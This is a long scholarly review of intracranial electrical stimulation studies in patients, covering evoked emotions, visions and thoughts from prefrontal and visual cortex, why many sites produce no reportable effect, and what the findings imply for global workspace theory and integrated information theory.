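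Many reports followed the current closely. One man felt slightly angry when his orbitofrontal cortex received 5 milliamperes, and at 7 he became very upset and cried. Another patient put numbers on a bad smell as the clinician raised the pulse frequency:

| Pulses per second | How distasteful the smell was |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 60% |

After a one-second burst at 50 pulses per second at the same site, the patient rated the smell only 15 percent bad. Duration probably matters as well as frequency.

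Yih and colleagues write that intensity rose and fell with stimulation in every case, but some of the reports they list don't fit that pattern. When the current at one site rose from 8 to 10 milliamperes, a broad smell "became nothing". In about 40 percent of the 71 changes listed, an experience appeared or disappeared, which shows a threshold but not a gradual rise. In other changes, one kind of experience replaced another. For example, one patient's hot flash gave way to a feeling of needing to fight when the current fell from 5 to 4 milliamperes.

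Raccah and colleagues describe the finding as a significant linear correlation, which claims more than the analysis supports. The statistical tests that Yih's team describes compare how often different kinds of experience occurred in each region and do not fit a line relating current to intensity. The records also came from routine clinical sessions, the same person asked the questions and adjusted the stimulator, and only 11 of the 18 patients had sham trials.

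The case reports still make it likely that the current caused the emotions, since the same patient often gained and lost a feeling as the current changed. They give much less support to the idea that the emotions strengthened in proportion to the current. The newer cingulate preprint can't resolve this, because it excluded responses that did not grow with stimulation intensity.

### Ten patients with effects from the lateral surface

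The lateral prefrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex on the brain's outer surface. Its upper portion is called dorsolateral and its lower portion ventrolateral. Theories that tie visual consciousness to the front of the brain usually concern this region, because brain scans often show more activity there when people report seeing a stimulus than when they miss it.

Raccah and colleagues found only five papers describing effects other than movement from stimulating it. Teams led by Blanke and by Vignal each published one in 2000, and Vaca's team followed in 2011, Popa's in 2016 and Liu's in 2020. The five papers describe ten patients in total.

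| Paper | Patients | Site | Report | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanke | 1 | Left ventrolateral | Many things rushing closer, including a church and a castle | Vision or thought |
| Blanke | 1 | Left dorsolateral, toward the rear | A young man in the next room | Vision or thought |
| Vignal | 1 | Right ventrolateral | Many faces, and changes in the doctor's face | New percept or altered percept |
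| Vaca | 1 | Ventrolateral, toward the rear | Mirth, with laughter | Emotion |
| Popa | 1 | Dorsolateral | A change in thoughts | Thought |
| Popa | 2 | White matter beneath the rear lateral cortex | A change in thoughts | Thought |
| Liu | 1 | Left ventrolateral | A game that children play in summer | Thought |
| Liu | 1 | Left dorsolateral | "A person" | Thought |
| Liu | 1 | Ventrolateral, toward the rear | Complex sounds | Hearing |

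All the responsive sites were toward the rear of the lateral prefrontal cortex. The sounds probably arose elsewhere, since stimulating neighboring contacts over the upper temporal lobe had similar effects. There is no other known case of mirth evoked from the lateral prefrontal cortex, although stimulating a motor area and the lower temporal lobe has evoked it in other patients.

Half of the ten patients reported thoughts and nothing clearly sensory. Liu's patient who thought of a person could not describe what the person looked like, and confirmed that the experience was not visual. The difference between thoughts and sensory experiences matters because some researchers, including Malach in *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception*, deny that the prefrontal cortex has a general role in seeing but expect it to support conscious thought.

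Blanke's two patients are harder to classify. The first spoke of "a church, a castle, a big room" and said they came so fast that they were hard to see. The second described the clothing and appearance of a young man in the adjoining room. Blanke and colleagues judged these more likely to be visual hallucinations than thoughts. They argued that when a seizure begins with an intrusive thought, the same word or phrase tends to recur and the patient often has trouble speaking. Neither patient showed these signs, and people with intrusive thoughts do not usually report a change in what they perceive.

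The patients' other remarks suggest that they were having thoughts rather than seeing things. Stimulating a site next to the first patient's original one brought on "a lot of thoughts", too many to retain, and the second patient likened the experience to "an idea or thought". Liu and colleagues later stimulated similar sites in the left hemisphere and evoked thoughts without any perceptual change. This makes it more plausible that Blanke's patients were having thoughts, but it does not settle the question. A person can imagine a castle vividly enough to describe it in visual terms, and a brief bedside report may not distinguish imagining from seeing.

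Malach suggests another explanation, that current spread into fiber pathways and produced the hallucinations at a distance. Popa's two white-matter cases show that stimulating fibers beneath this cortex can have a noticeable effect, though it evoked thoughts rather than visions. Malach also warns against building general theories on rare cases, a sensible warning that applies equally to using these reports as evidence that the prefrontal cortex produces thoughts.

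### The doctor's changing face

Vignal's patient matters most because the patient may have been describing a change to something already in view. Stimulating the right ventrolateral cortex consistently evoked faces in two sessions. The patient saw many faces, one with glasses and others with hats. While looking at the doctor, the patient said it was "as if your face was transformed", and later that the face had been remodeled into another one.

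If the current really altered the patient's view of the doctor, this is the only known case in which stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex changed ongoing perception. Stimulating the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces, is known to cause such changes. It distorts how the patient sees faces, almost always one the patient is looking at.

Vignal's patient also saw faces when there was no face to distort. Raccah and colleagues point out that the patient had similar hallucinations while looking at the doctor's lab coat, before looking at the doctor's face, and then referred back to them by saying "many faces again". The current may therefore have evoked imaginary faces that the patient saw in place of the doctor's face or on top of it.

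The patient's wording partly supports each reading. The doctor's face appeared "one time without glasses, once with a hat", and some of the hallucinated faces had also had glasses or hats, which suggests that a single hallucination carried over to a new background. But the patient also said that it was "always the same face", which fits an altered view of the doctor better than a series of strangers. Both effects might have occurred together.

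Malach notes that parts of the prefrontal cortex respond to faces in brain scans and seem especially sensitive to the eyes, so a face effect at this site is not entirely surprising. To separate the two readings, an experimenter would need to stimulate the same site while the patient looked at faces, objects and a blank wall, and ask what changed each time. A distortion limited to real faces would suggest altered perception, while faces that appeared against every background would suggest hallucination. Even a clear distortion would not show whether the change began under the electrode or in a connected visual area.

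### Stimulation during a perceptual task

Most patients in these studies had no perceptual task, so they might not have reported a slight loss of visual contrast. Raccah and colleagues therefore called for experiments that stimulate the prefrontal cortex while patients perform controlled tasks.

Recent work has not clearly supplied them. Deng and colleagues' study and the newer cingulate preprint add many sites on the brain's inner surface, but neither covers the lateral prefrontal cortex. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 intracranial articles published between 2001 and 2025, nearly all about recording brain activity. They propose timing stimulation to the appearance of a stimulus, and cite work on the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They also mention a study in which stimulating the subthalamic nucleus,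 deep below the cortex, did not affect how patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder perceived barely visible stimuli. Neither example involves the prefrontal cortex. Because the review was not systematic and dealt mainly with recordings, it could have missed a relevant stimulation experiment.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Stockart and colleagues describe two studies in which patients with mostly prefrontal electrodes (six in one study, nine in the other) reported whether they saw faint striped patterns. Those studies only recorded brain activity. Delivering current on a random half of the trials would show whether prefrontal stimulation makes patients miss patterns they would otherwise see, even if they never notice a change.

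## Why current at some sites changes nothing the patient can report

For a patient to report an effect, the current must excite or inhibit neurons near the electrode, and the change must spread along connections to other areas. It must then alter something the brain represents, and the patient must notice and describe the difference. A site is silent if any step fails, so two sites may be silent for different reasons.

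### How stimulation produces a flash of light

Researchers understand this process best in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which neighboring patches of tissue respond to neighboring places. A patch's receptive field is the part of the visual field that drives it. Stimulating V1 makes a patient see a small flash, called a phosphene. According to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, the flash moves when the patient's eyes move, as expected if V1 maps positions relative to the gaze.

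Winawer and Parvizi (2016), in *Linking Electrical Stimulation of Human Primary Visual Cortex*, tested whether the flash also appears where the map predicts. They measured the receptive fields of five V1 sites in four patients by recording responses to flickering bars. A day or two later they stimulated the same sites, and the patients drew the outline of each flash. At four sites the drawings overlapped well with the receptive field. The fifth site covered the center of gaze, where receptive fields are too small for this method to measure well. Patients reported nothing on the 13 sham trials and missed only four real stimulations.

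The size of the flash depended on the electrical charge. Each pulse sends current one way and then back, and the charge in one phase is

charge per phase = current × pulse width.

A current of 4 milliamperes lasting 0.2 milliseconds therefore delivers 0.8 microcoulombs. Fifty such pulses deliver 40 microcoulombs, counting one phase of each.

For a given charge, flashes at different sites differed in area by a factor of up to about 1,000. V1 devotes far more tissue to the center of gaze than to the edges of vision, so an active patch of the same size covers a tiny central spot or a large region at the side. Winawer and Parvizi traced each drawing back onto the patient's V1 map to estimate how much cortex had been active. These estimates varied much less between sites, and at each site they followed a power law:

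A = bQ^m, with m < 1.

A is the active area, Q is the total charge, and b and m are constants fitted to each site. Because m is below 1, each equal increase in charge adds less area than the last. Patients' intensity ratings followed the same kind of curve, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.44, so doubling the charge would raise a rating by only about 12 to 36 percent.

At high charges, the estimated active area reached 1 square centimeter, extending well beyond the edges of the contact. *A novel simulation paradigm utilising MRI-derived phosphene maps for cortical prosthetic vision* uses another model, which limits the active region to 5.3 millimeters across, or about 0.22 square centimeters. The amount of tissue a clinical pulse affects is therefore quite uncertain, even in the best-studied brain area. The larger estimate also comes from drawings, so it misses any active tissue that added nothing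 to the flash.

Total charge alone doesn't determine the effect. The active area stayed small when the pulse rate was below about 15 per second or the charge per phase was below about 0.7 microcoulombs. Intensity ratings depended on the pulse rate but not on the charge per phase. The computer model in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* reproduces the drawn sizes fairly well (r = 0.83), and in the model, too, the same charge can produce flashes of different sizes.

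The close match between receptive field and flash shows that the stimulated patch of V1 determines where the patient sees the light, but not that V1 produces the experience on its own. Winawer and Parvizi point out that the evoked activity spreads from V1 to other areas, which allows the patient to judge and describe the flash.

### Did silent sites receive too little current?

The simplest explanation for silence is that the pulses were too weak. To test it, Fox and colleagues recorded the lowest current that evoked an effect at each responsive contact and the highest current that failed to evoke one at each silent contact. The averages, in milliamperes, were:

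| Network | Lowest effective current at responsive contacts | Highest current at silent contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | 4.72 | 6.67 |
| Visual | 4.16 | 6.72 |
| Salience | 4.97 | 6.32 |
| Dorsal attention | 5.50 | 7.95 |
| Frontoparietal | 4.41 | 6.62 |
| Limbic | 4.41 | 5.82 |
| Default | 4.88 | 6.61 |

In every network, silent contacts received more current on average than responsive contacts needed. In the default network, stimulation seldom evoked a report. If its silent contacts had the same range of thresholds as its responsive ones, roughly 70 percent of them should have responded at the currents they received, assuming that thresholds and delivered currents are independent and normally distributed. Too little current could explain some silent contacts, but not most of them.

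Average thresholds also differed little between networks, with network membership accounting for about 3 percent of the variation. A network's average threshold had almost no correlation with its elicitation rate (r = 0.01), but with only seven networks, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.75 to 0.76. Fox and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 3.7, meaning that the data were 3.7 times as probable if there was no correlation as if there was one. This is moderate evidence at best, and in the 17-network version the factor was only 2.4.

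Another weakness of the threshold comparison is that only responsive contacts have a measured threshold. Suppose five contacts in a sensory area have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 milliamperes, and five in an association area have thresholds of 3, 5, 7, 14 and 18. With a limit of 10 milliamperes, all the sensory contacts respond and two of the association contacts are silent. The average measured threshold is 5 in both areas, even though the association area is harder to excite. Fox and colleagues conclude that higher thresholds cannot explain the low rates in association networks. Their data support the narrower conclusion that most silent contacts did not respond at currents that usually work elsewhere in the same network.

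Two other studies suggest that thresholds sometimes rise outside the early visual areas. In *Neural Substrates of External and Internal Visual Sensations*, internal visual sensations needed significantly more current than ones that seemed external. Internal sensations were relatively common in the lower and inner temporal lobe and in the posterior cingulate cortex. In *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation*, nine volunteers saw flashes when a magnetic coil stimulated occipital or parietal cortex through the skull. Parietal flashes required an average of 61 percent of the stimulator's maximum output, compared with 50 percent for occipital flashes. The depth of the tissue beneath the skull might account for part of that difference, so this study is weaker evidence about the cortex itself.

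Fox and colleagues also considered myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibers, because sensory and motor networks contain more of it. Average myelin content did not significantly predict elicitation rates, with correlations of 0.13 across seven networks and 0.31 across 17. However, the myelin values came from scans of people other than the patients, and the interval around the 17-network correlation extends to 0.69. The data therefore don't support myelin as an explanation, but they don't rule out a moderate contribution.

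Even in visual cortex, patients reported no effect from stimulation at almost half of the contacts. Fox and colleagues think this is mainly because clinicians chose the stimulation settings for safety and surgical mapping. Nobody knows how many silent sites would respond to stronger current.

### Excitation and inhibition

Current that reaches the tissue may excite neurons or suppress them. Mohan, Watrous and colleagues studied this in patients at eight hospitals in *The effects of direct brain stimulation in humans* (2020). While patients rested with their eyes open, the researchers delivered half-second bursts at 10 to 200 pulses per second, using up to 1.5 milliamperes through depth electrodes and up to 3 through surface electrodes. After removing recordings distorted by the stimulator, they had data for 264 stimulation sites in 94 patients.

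The team measured high-frequency activity, the strength of the brain's electrical signal between 30 and 100 Hz, which roughly tracks how often nearby neurons fire. They compared the half second before each burst with a half second starting 100 milliseconds after it. Activity fell at more recording sites than it rose. Increases were most common when depth electrodes delivered strong current at high pulse rates. In one patient, 1 milliampere at a single site in the temporal lobe lowered activity across much of the brain at 10 pulses per second and raised it at 200.

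Stimulation raised activity more often near white matter, the fibers that connect brain areas, than within gray matter, where the neurons' cell bodies lie. Drawing on computer models, Mohan and colleagues suggest that rapid pulses excite passing fibers that slower pulses leave unaffected. Only 16 percent of patients showed similar patterns of change when different sites were stimulated.

A second study, *Direct electrical stimulation of the human brain has inverse effects*, covered 45 awake patients. Stronger stimulation reduced activity between 29 and 52 Hz and increased slower theta waves, between 4 and 7 Hz. Total charge drove both changes. Both studies found that clinical stimulation often suppresses fast activity. This could make a site silent if a resting patient doesn't notice the suppression.

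But suppression can't be the whole explanation, because surface contacts at 50 pulses per second mostly lowered activity in Mohan and colleagues' study, while similar pulses in visual cortex make people see flashes. Neurons in the study may have been excited during a burst and fallen quiet by the time the measurement began. The currents were also lower than those that typically evoked reports at Stanford, and the study measured neuronal activity, not what patients felt. It is direct evidence that stimulation settings change how neurons respond, but not that they determine which sites are silent. Parvizi typically used 50 pulses per second in every network, so pulse rate could explain differences between networks only if their tissue responds differently to the same pulses.

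### Dispersal and amplification

Association cortex contains many hubs, which are areas with many long-distance connections. Fox and colleagues, drawing on *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans* (Khambhati, Kahn and colleagues, 2019), propose that the effect of a pulse at a hub weakens quickly as it disperses through these connections. In a sensory area with fewer connections, the activity would stay concentrated and be more likely to produce a distinct sensation.

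Experiments support the claim that connections shape how activity spreads. *Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power* reports on 72 sites in the inner temporal lobe. Stimulation in or near white matter changed theta waves in distant, connected areas, while the average effect of stimulation in gray matter was indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between closeness to white matter and distant effects was modest, at 0.33.

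*Stimulation-Based Control of Dynamic Brain Networks* comes closer to the idea of dispersal, but it is a simulation, built on real maps of the brain's wiring. Stimulating the regions that can most easily move the brain into nearby states activated the whole network but barely changed the pattern of connections between areas. If association hubs are among these regions, a pulse there could spread widely without much altering what the brain is doing. The simulation cannot show whether a person would notice.

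Popa's two white-matter cases suggest that wide spread does not guarantee silence, either. To test dispersal directly, researchers would need to stimulate silent and responsive sites with the same current, record the spread from each, and ask the patient about any effect. Mohan and colleagues measured the spread and Fox and colleagues studied reports, but neither group did both.

Amplification is a related explanation. Sensory areas send strong projections to later stages of processing, and these projections might enlarge a small disturbance until the patient notices it. According to Fox and colleagues, association areas have weaker projections of this kind, so a similar disturbance there might die out. This would fit the finding in *Neural Substrates of External and Internal Visual Sensations* that stimulation evokes external visual sensations far more readily in early visual areas than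 in later ones. However, the organization of neurons within each area could produce the same pattern. Fox and colleagues consider amplification a plausible explanation of their results but did not test it.

### Neurons with mixed tuning

Neurons in sensory cortex often respond to one feature, and their neighbors respond to similar ones. A crude pulse therefore excites many neurons that represent nearly the same thing, such as light at one place in the visual field. Many neurons in association cortex have mixed tuning, meaning they respond to combinations of what a person perceives, does and intends. Neighboring neurons there may respond to quite different combinations, so exciting them together may not produce a pattern that represents anything in particular.

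The number of neurons needed to produce a flash indirectly supports this explanation. *The impact of synchronous versus asynchronous electrical stimulation in artificial vision* reports that fine electrodes inside V1 can evoke flashes with a few tens of microamperes. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* reports that such stimulation activates an estimated tens to thousands of neurons. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that a clinical pulse activates about 500,000 cells, yet such pulses evoke no report at most contacts in association networks. Activating a small group of similarly tuned V1 neurons therefore seems more likely to produce a reportable experience than activating a much larger group elsewhere, which usually produces none.

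A simplified calculation shows how much mixed tuning could matter. Represent the influence of each excited neuron as an arrow of length one, pointing in the direction of the feature it prefers. If N neurons prefer the same feature, their arrows add up to length N. If their preferences are random and independent, the expected length is only about √N. For 500,000 neurons,

√500,000 ≈ 707,

or about 0.14 percent of the total when all the arrows align.

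Even so, the remaining influence equals that of about 700 aligned neurons, which is within the range that produces a flash in V1. Mixed tuning alone is therefore not enough to make a site silent. The neurons' combined influence would also have to be in a direction that the receiving areas barely respond to, or be too weak relative to their ongoing activity. Recordings from single neurons do show complex tuning in prefrontal, orbitofrontal, inner temporal and posterior cingulate cortex. But the claim that this tuning causes the silence is conjecture, because nobody in these studies compared the tuning of neurons at silent and responsive sites.

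An experiment could test whether mixed tuning or weak current explains the lack of an effect. If mixed tuning is the obstacle, raising the current should mostly activate more neurons with conflicting preferences, whereas pulses patterned to match the neurons' natural activity might evoke an effect. Fox and colleagues also raise the possibility that association areas interpret and regulate information from sensory areas but are not well placed to change experience directly. If so, even a perfectly matched pattern might evoke nothing.

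Any explanation must also account for the association sites that do respond. Fox and colleagues suggest that whether stimulation produces an effect may depend on how strongly association and sensory networks are coupled at that moment. If so, the same site should respond at some times and not at others, since coupling changes from moment to moment. Their scoring would tend to miss such effects, because they counted an effect only if it recurred every time they repeated the stimulation.

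### Effects the patient misses

A pulse might change experience without the patient reporting it. The effect could be too vague to describe, or the patient could mistake it for a passing thought. The second risk is greatest in the default network, which is active when the mind wanders. Fox and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that patients confuse the two. Patients describe the effects in detail, they rarely report effects after sham stimulation, and a busy hospital room with dozens of stimulations in a row is a poor setting for daydreaming.

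That last argument is weaker than it seems, because a cautious patient gives few false reports but also misses many faint effects. In a standard model of detection, the patient says yes when an internal signal exceeds some threshold. Suppose the signal varies randomly and exceeds the threshold on 9.5 percent of sham trials, the rate of false reports at Stanford. If stimulation raises the signal by one standard deviation, the patient will report it only 38 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for a rise of three standard deviations. The sham trials are therefore little help in judging how often patients miss faint effects, though repeated stimulation with rising current gave patients more than one chance to notice them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how many effects patients missed. They doubt that missed effects could explain a fourfold difference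 between networks, which is reasonable if most evoked effects are strong.

Some effects appear only when the patient tries to do something. In one of the Stanford cases, stimulation left a patient unable to repeat the sentence "If she comes, I will go," a problem the patient might never have noticed while lying silently. The effects of posterior cingulate stimulation on memory, and of default network stimulation on creative thinking, also appeared only in tests. *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?* adds that such results vary widely with the location and timing of the current, so a single test that finds no impairment can't establish that the stimulation had no effect.

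## What the stimulation results show about global workspace theory and integrated information theory

Few theorists of consciousness have said what electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex should do. Raccah and colleagues therefore worked out most of the predictions themselves, and they caution that other researchers may not accept them. One of the three researchers, the philosopher Ned Block, had already argued that prefrontal activity in consciousness experiments may reflect thinking about a stimulus instead of experiencing it. Because critics of workspace theory made the predictions it appears to fail, those predictions need as much checking as the data.

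### Predictions for prefrontal stimulation

Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* (2022), points out that proponents of global workspace theory have described the workspace in two ways. In one, it is like a blackboard. The prefrontal cortex (PFC) holds its own copy of a content, and other systems read the copy. In the other, it is like a router. The content stays in the sensory areas, and prefrontal activity connects it to the systems for memory, reasoning and speech. Block, in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), describes the prefrontal part of the router version as a pointer, the computing term for a stored address. A pointer to a face contains no picture of the face, but a system that follows it retrieves the face from visual cortex.

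If the prefrontal cortex holds copies, stimulating it should change those copies and therefore what the patient sees. If it holds pointers, stimulation might weaken a pointer, making something in view fade. It might also redirect the pointer, making the patient aware of something the sensory areas had been processing unconsciously.

Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious when another mental state represents it. They also come in copy and pointer versions. In one pointer version, the prefrontal cortex classifies sensory activity as reflecting the world, the person's own imagination, or noise. Local recurrence theories hold that feedback among sensory areas is enough for conscious perception.

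| View | What makes a perception conscious | Expected effect of prefrontal stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace theory with copies | A prefrontal copy that other systems can use | The content changes or disappears, and a hallucination is possible |
| Workspace theory with pointers | Prefrontal activity that connects sensory content to other systems | Something in view fades, or other sensory content replaces it |
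| Higher-order theories | A further state about the perception, usually prefrontal | The percept changes, or seems imagined or unreal |
| Local recurrence theories | Feedback among sensory areas | Perception stays the same, though thoughts may occur |
| Integrated information theory | An integrated cause-effect structure, mainly in posterior cortex | Fewer changes than posterior stimulation produces |

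The table differs from Raccah and colleagues on hallucinations. They argue that workspace and higher-order theories predict changes to what a patient is already perceiving, but not new experiences unrelated to it. That follows if prefrontal representations are pointers, which have no perceptual content of their own, but it doesn't clearly follow if they are copies. In Michel's description of the copy version, the prefrontal representation constitutes the experience, so current that created one should produce an experience of something that isn't there. Blanke's patient who described a church and a castle would then count in favor of prefrontal copies, provided the patient saw them rather than merely thought of them. Two ambiguous patients are weak evidence, but a proponent of copies can still treat prefrontal hallucinations as relevant.

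### The argument from the doctor's face

The case that Raccah and colleagues make against workspace theory has four premises and a conclusion:

1. According to workspace theory, what a patient sees at a given moment depends on prefrontal activity at that moment.
2. Clinical current disturbs this activity enough to change anything that depends on it.
3. A patient whose perception changed would notice and say so.
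4. Patients almost never say that prefrontal stimulation changed what they were perceiving.
5. Therefore, what a patient sees does not depend on prefrontal activity in the way workspace theory describes.

This argument is stronger than one based on low elicitation rates, because other association areas also have low rates and no workspace theorist predicted that crude pulses would create new experiences. An awake patient with open eyes is already seeing the room and the doctor's face, so every prefrontal stimulation was a chance to disturb what the patient was seeing, even when the clinician wasn't interested in vision. Patients do mention such disturbances in this setting, as when stimulation of the fusiform gyrus distorts the faces they see.

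Premise 4 is well supported. Raccah and colleagues refer to hundreds of studies and thousands of patients, and among lateral prefrontal sites they found only one possible exception, Vignal's patient. Block wrote in 2024 that the literature contains no indication of such changes. That is a little too strong, because the 2021 paper he co-wrote left Vignal's case open, and the newer cingulate preprint includes a few patients whose vision may have blurred. Still, these cases are far rarer than one would expect if prefrontal current regularly disturbed vision. Most critics have questioned one of the other premises.

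### Does seeing depend on prefrontal activity?

Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) reject premise 1 in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s as a psychological account that made no claims about the cortex. He and his co-authors write that it does not require the prefrontal cortex for conscious vision, but does not rule out a role for it. In their view, a conscious event can begin in visual, parietal or prefrontal cortex and spread through the connected cortex and thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

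This reply protects Baars's version of the theory but not the neuronal version developed by Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux. Melloni and colleagues, including Dehaene, state in their protocol that every conscious experience comes with activation of a network of frontal and parietal areas. Baars and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that the prefrontal cortex may be necessary for visual consciousness. If it is, the stimulation results are a problem for their version too. Some of their evidence concerns the frontal eye field, an area that helps control gaze. Neurons there respond within about 60 milliseconds, but Baars and colleagues place visual awareness much later, at roughly 300 milliseconds. The early activity shows that a frontal area takes part in processing the stimulus, but not that awareness depends on that area.

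Defenders of the neuronal version have a better reply, based on its account of timing. According to Melloni and colleagues, the workspace ignites when something appears and again when it disappears. While a picture stays the same, the workspace can return to baseline and be used for other thoughts, and temporary changes in the connections between neurons preserve the information about the picture. So when a patient has been looking at a motionless face for some time, there may be no prefrontal activity about the face for the current to disturb.

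That reply conflicts with what the patient would say, which is that they saw the face the whole time. Block describes researchers who have considered whether people are conscious of a steady picture only in short bursts, despite what they report. If workspace theorists take that option, they can no longer judge the theory by people's reports. The reply also doesn't account for a doctor who moves, speaks and asks questions. These changes give the workspace plenty to update, so some stimulation should have coincided with an update.

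### Distributed coding and damaged pointers

Naccache and colleagues replied to Raccah's team in 2021 by questioning premise 2. According to Block, they argued that the prefrontal cortex spreads its representations across many neurons in many places, so local stimulation there should not be expected to produce a coherent percept and may work less well than in perceptual areas.

A toy calculation shows why the spread matters. Suppose that 100 patches of prefrontal cortex each contribute 1 unit of evidence that the patient is seeing a face, and that later systems add the contributions. The total is 100. If current reverses the contribution of one patch from 1 to −1, the total is

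99 − 1 = 98,

and the patient should notice little. Now suppose that a single patch of visual cortex represents one place in the visual field. The same reversal changes the whole signal for that place. Equal currents can therefore have very unequal effects, even if experience depends on both areas.

Raccah and colleagues accept that prefrontal coding is less local, but they still expect stimulation to cause some disturbance, as it does in orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. The results from those regions show that current in association cortex can alter experience. But lateral prefrontal cortex need not respond in the same way, since the brain may represent smells and bodily states more locally than whatever lateral prefrontal cortex contributes to vision.

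In his 2024 answer, Block grants that prefrontal representation is distributed and that current might work less well there. He replies that the important finding is the lack of any change in ongoing perception. He thinks this objection also applies if prefrontal cortex holds pointers to perceptual representations, since current might degrade a pointer enough to disturb the experience, or make it point to a different representation. He concedes that this is a null result and should be interpreted with caution.

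How much stimulation would disturb a pointer depends on how the brain stores it. If a computer stores the address of a face as 0110 and one digit flips, it looks in the wrong place, and the error is large. If it stores every digit three times and takes a majority vote, the same flip has no effect. Stimulation would easily disrupt a prefrontal pointer with no such redundancy, so a lack of effect would be strong evidence against one, but a redundant pointer could survive local current. Block lists how to find these pointers as an open question, and until someone finds them, nobody can calculate what a clinical pulse would do to one.

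Workspace theorists who rely on redundancy make their theory harder to test, because the more widely a representation spreads, the less any local intervention can show whether experience depends on it. They would need to say how many sites an experimenter must disturb at once before the patient's vision should change.

### Changes that patients might not report

Block cites Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2020) for the possibility that stimulation affects the ability to report a change, which challenges premise 3. Their paper came out the year before the one by Raccah's team, so it was not a reply to it. This is possible because workspace theory assigns noticing and reporting to the same network that makes contents conscious. The current would have to keep the change itself from reaching awareness or memory, because a clinician would usually notice a simple loss of speech and the patient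 could describe it afterwards.

Michel argues that patients can fail to notice even large deficits. Hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field, often follows a stroke, and estimates of how many patients are unaware of it range from 19 to 88 percent. He suggests that prefrontal damage makes such unawareness more likely because the prefrontal cortex helps people monitor their own perception. He applies the same reasoning to the lack of reports after prefrontal stimulation.

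The analogy with hemianopia is imperfect. A stroke causes a lasting loss, and the patient must compare present vision with a memory from before the illness. During stimulation, a clinician switches the current on and off within one session, which makes the comparison much easier. Patients are most likely to overlook a change when something fails to appear, because they may have no sign that anything is missing. They are less likely to overlook a change in the shape of the doctor's face.

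Stimulation has produced a deficit of the kind Michel has in mind. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2005) stimulated the superior occipitofrontal fasciculus, a bundle of fibers that ends in lateral prefrontal cortex, and the patient temporarily neglected one side of space. The patient was trying to mark the middle of a line at the time, a standard test in which someone who neglects the left side places the mark too far to the right. Herbet and colleagues (2017) induced neglect by stimulating a different bundle, the inferior occipitofrontal fasciculus. Michel, who describes both studies, thinks the neglect would probably have gone undetected without the line task.

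These cases are good evidence that patients do not always mention a change. They are weaker evidence that the prefrontal cortex makes vision conscious, because current in a fiber bundle can affect the areas at both ends, so the neglect may have arisen elsewhere. Researchers also disagree about what a person with neglect has lost. Michel argues that the preserved visual processing in such patients shows that local processing is not enough for consciousness. Malach describes neglect as a failure of attention and notes that patients with damage to both parietal lobes can still consciously see things, despite a severe loss of control over attention.

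Michel objects more generally to using spontaneous reports, in an argument about patients with prefrontal damage. According to workspace theory, a person who reports seeing red has access to that content, so the report is evidence that the relevant mechanism still works. Such a report therefore could not show that consciousness survives without the mechanism. The same reasoning would apply to a stimulated patient who says that the doctor's face looks normal.

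The objection works against arguments that stimulation should abolish vision, but the argument from the doctor's face also concerns distortion. If stimulation altered a prefrontal copy of the face and left the rest of the workspace intact, the patient should see an altered face and be able to describe it, because they would still have access to the altered content. The objection therefore does little to defend a theory in which the prefrontal cortex holds detailed visual copies, and more to defend one in which it only lets content through.

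Michel concludes that researchers need to combine stimulation with behavioral tasks, and other evidence suggests that tasks can reveal effects that spontaneous reports miss. Del Cul and colleagues (2009) tested patients with prefrontal damage using backward masking, in which a second pattern makes a brief stimulus hard to see. The patients needed a longer interval between the stimulus and the pattern, and the damage reduced their ratings of the stimulus's visibility more than their accuracy in judging it. Grosbras and Paus (2003) found that people detected a faint stimulus more often when a magnetic pulse was applied through the skull over the frontal eye field 40 milliseconds before it.

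Both studies suggest that the front of the brain influences seeing, perhaps by directing attention, but neither shows that prefrontal activity is part of the experience. Still, a patient who had become worse at detecting faint, masked patterns could look at a well-lit face and truthfully report no change, so premise 3 is the argument's weakest step. The stimulation results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that lateral prefrontal cortex stores detailed visual copies locally, and much weaker evidence against the idea that a distributed network admits or blocks content.

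### The same scrutiny for integrated information theory

Supporters of IIT have drawn encouragement from the many effects of stimulating the back of the brain, but workspace theory predicts those effects too. Current in visual cortex creates a signal, the signal spreads forward, and if it is strong enough the workspace ignites. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives the support that a result E lends to IIT over workspace theory:

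odds after E = odds before E × P(E given IIT) / P(E given workspace theory).

If both theories make a flash from stimulating visual cortex equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the flash favors neither theory. Finding no effect on experience from prefrontal stimulation is more informative. Suppose the probability of that finding is 0.9 under IIT and 0.6 under workspace theory, with the lower figure allowing for distributed coding and missed effects. The ratio is then 1.5, which would move someone with even odds to 60 percent for IIT. These figures are only illustrative, but a much larger ratio would require rejecting most of the replies above.

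Silent sites at the back of the brain are a problem for IIT. The posterior hot zone includes the parietal lobe, to which the precuneus belongs, yet much of the surrounding posteromedial region is as silent as the front of the brain. If an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, and the activity of the physical substrate determines that structure, changing the activity should change the experience. IIT's proponents could reply that the silent tissue lies outside the substrate, that the pulse did not change the relevant activity, or that patients did not notice the change in their experience. Workspace theorists use the last two replies to explain silent sites in the prefrontal cortex. Accepting these replies for the back of the brain but not the front would require an independent reason.

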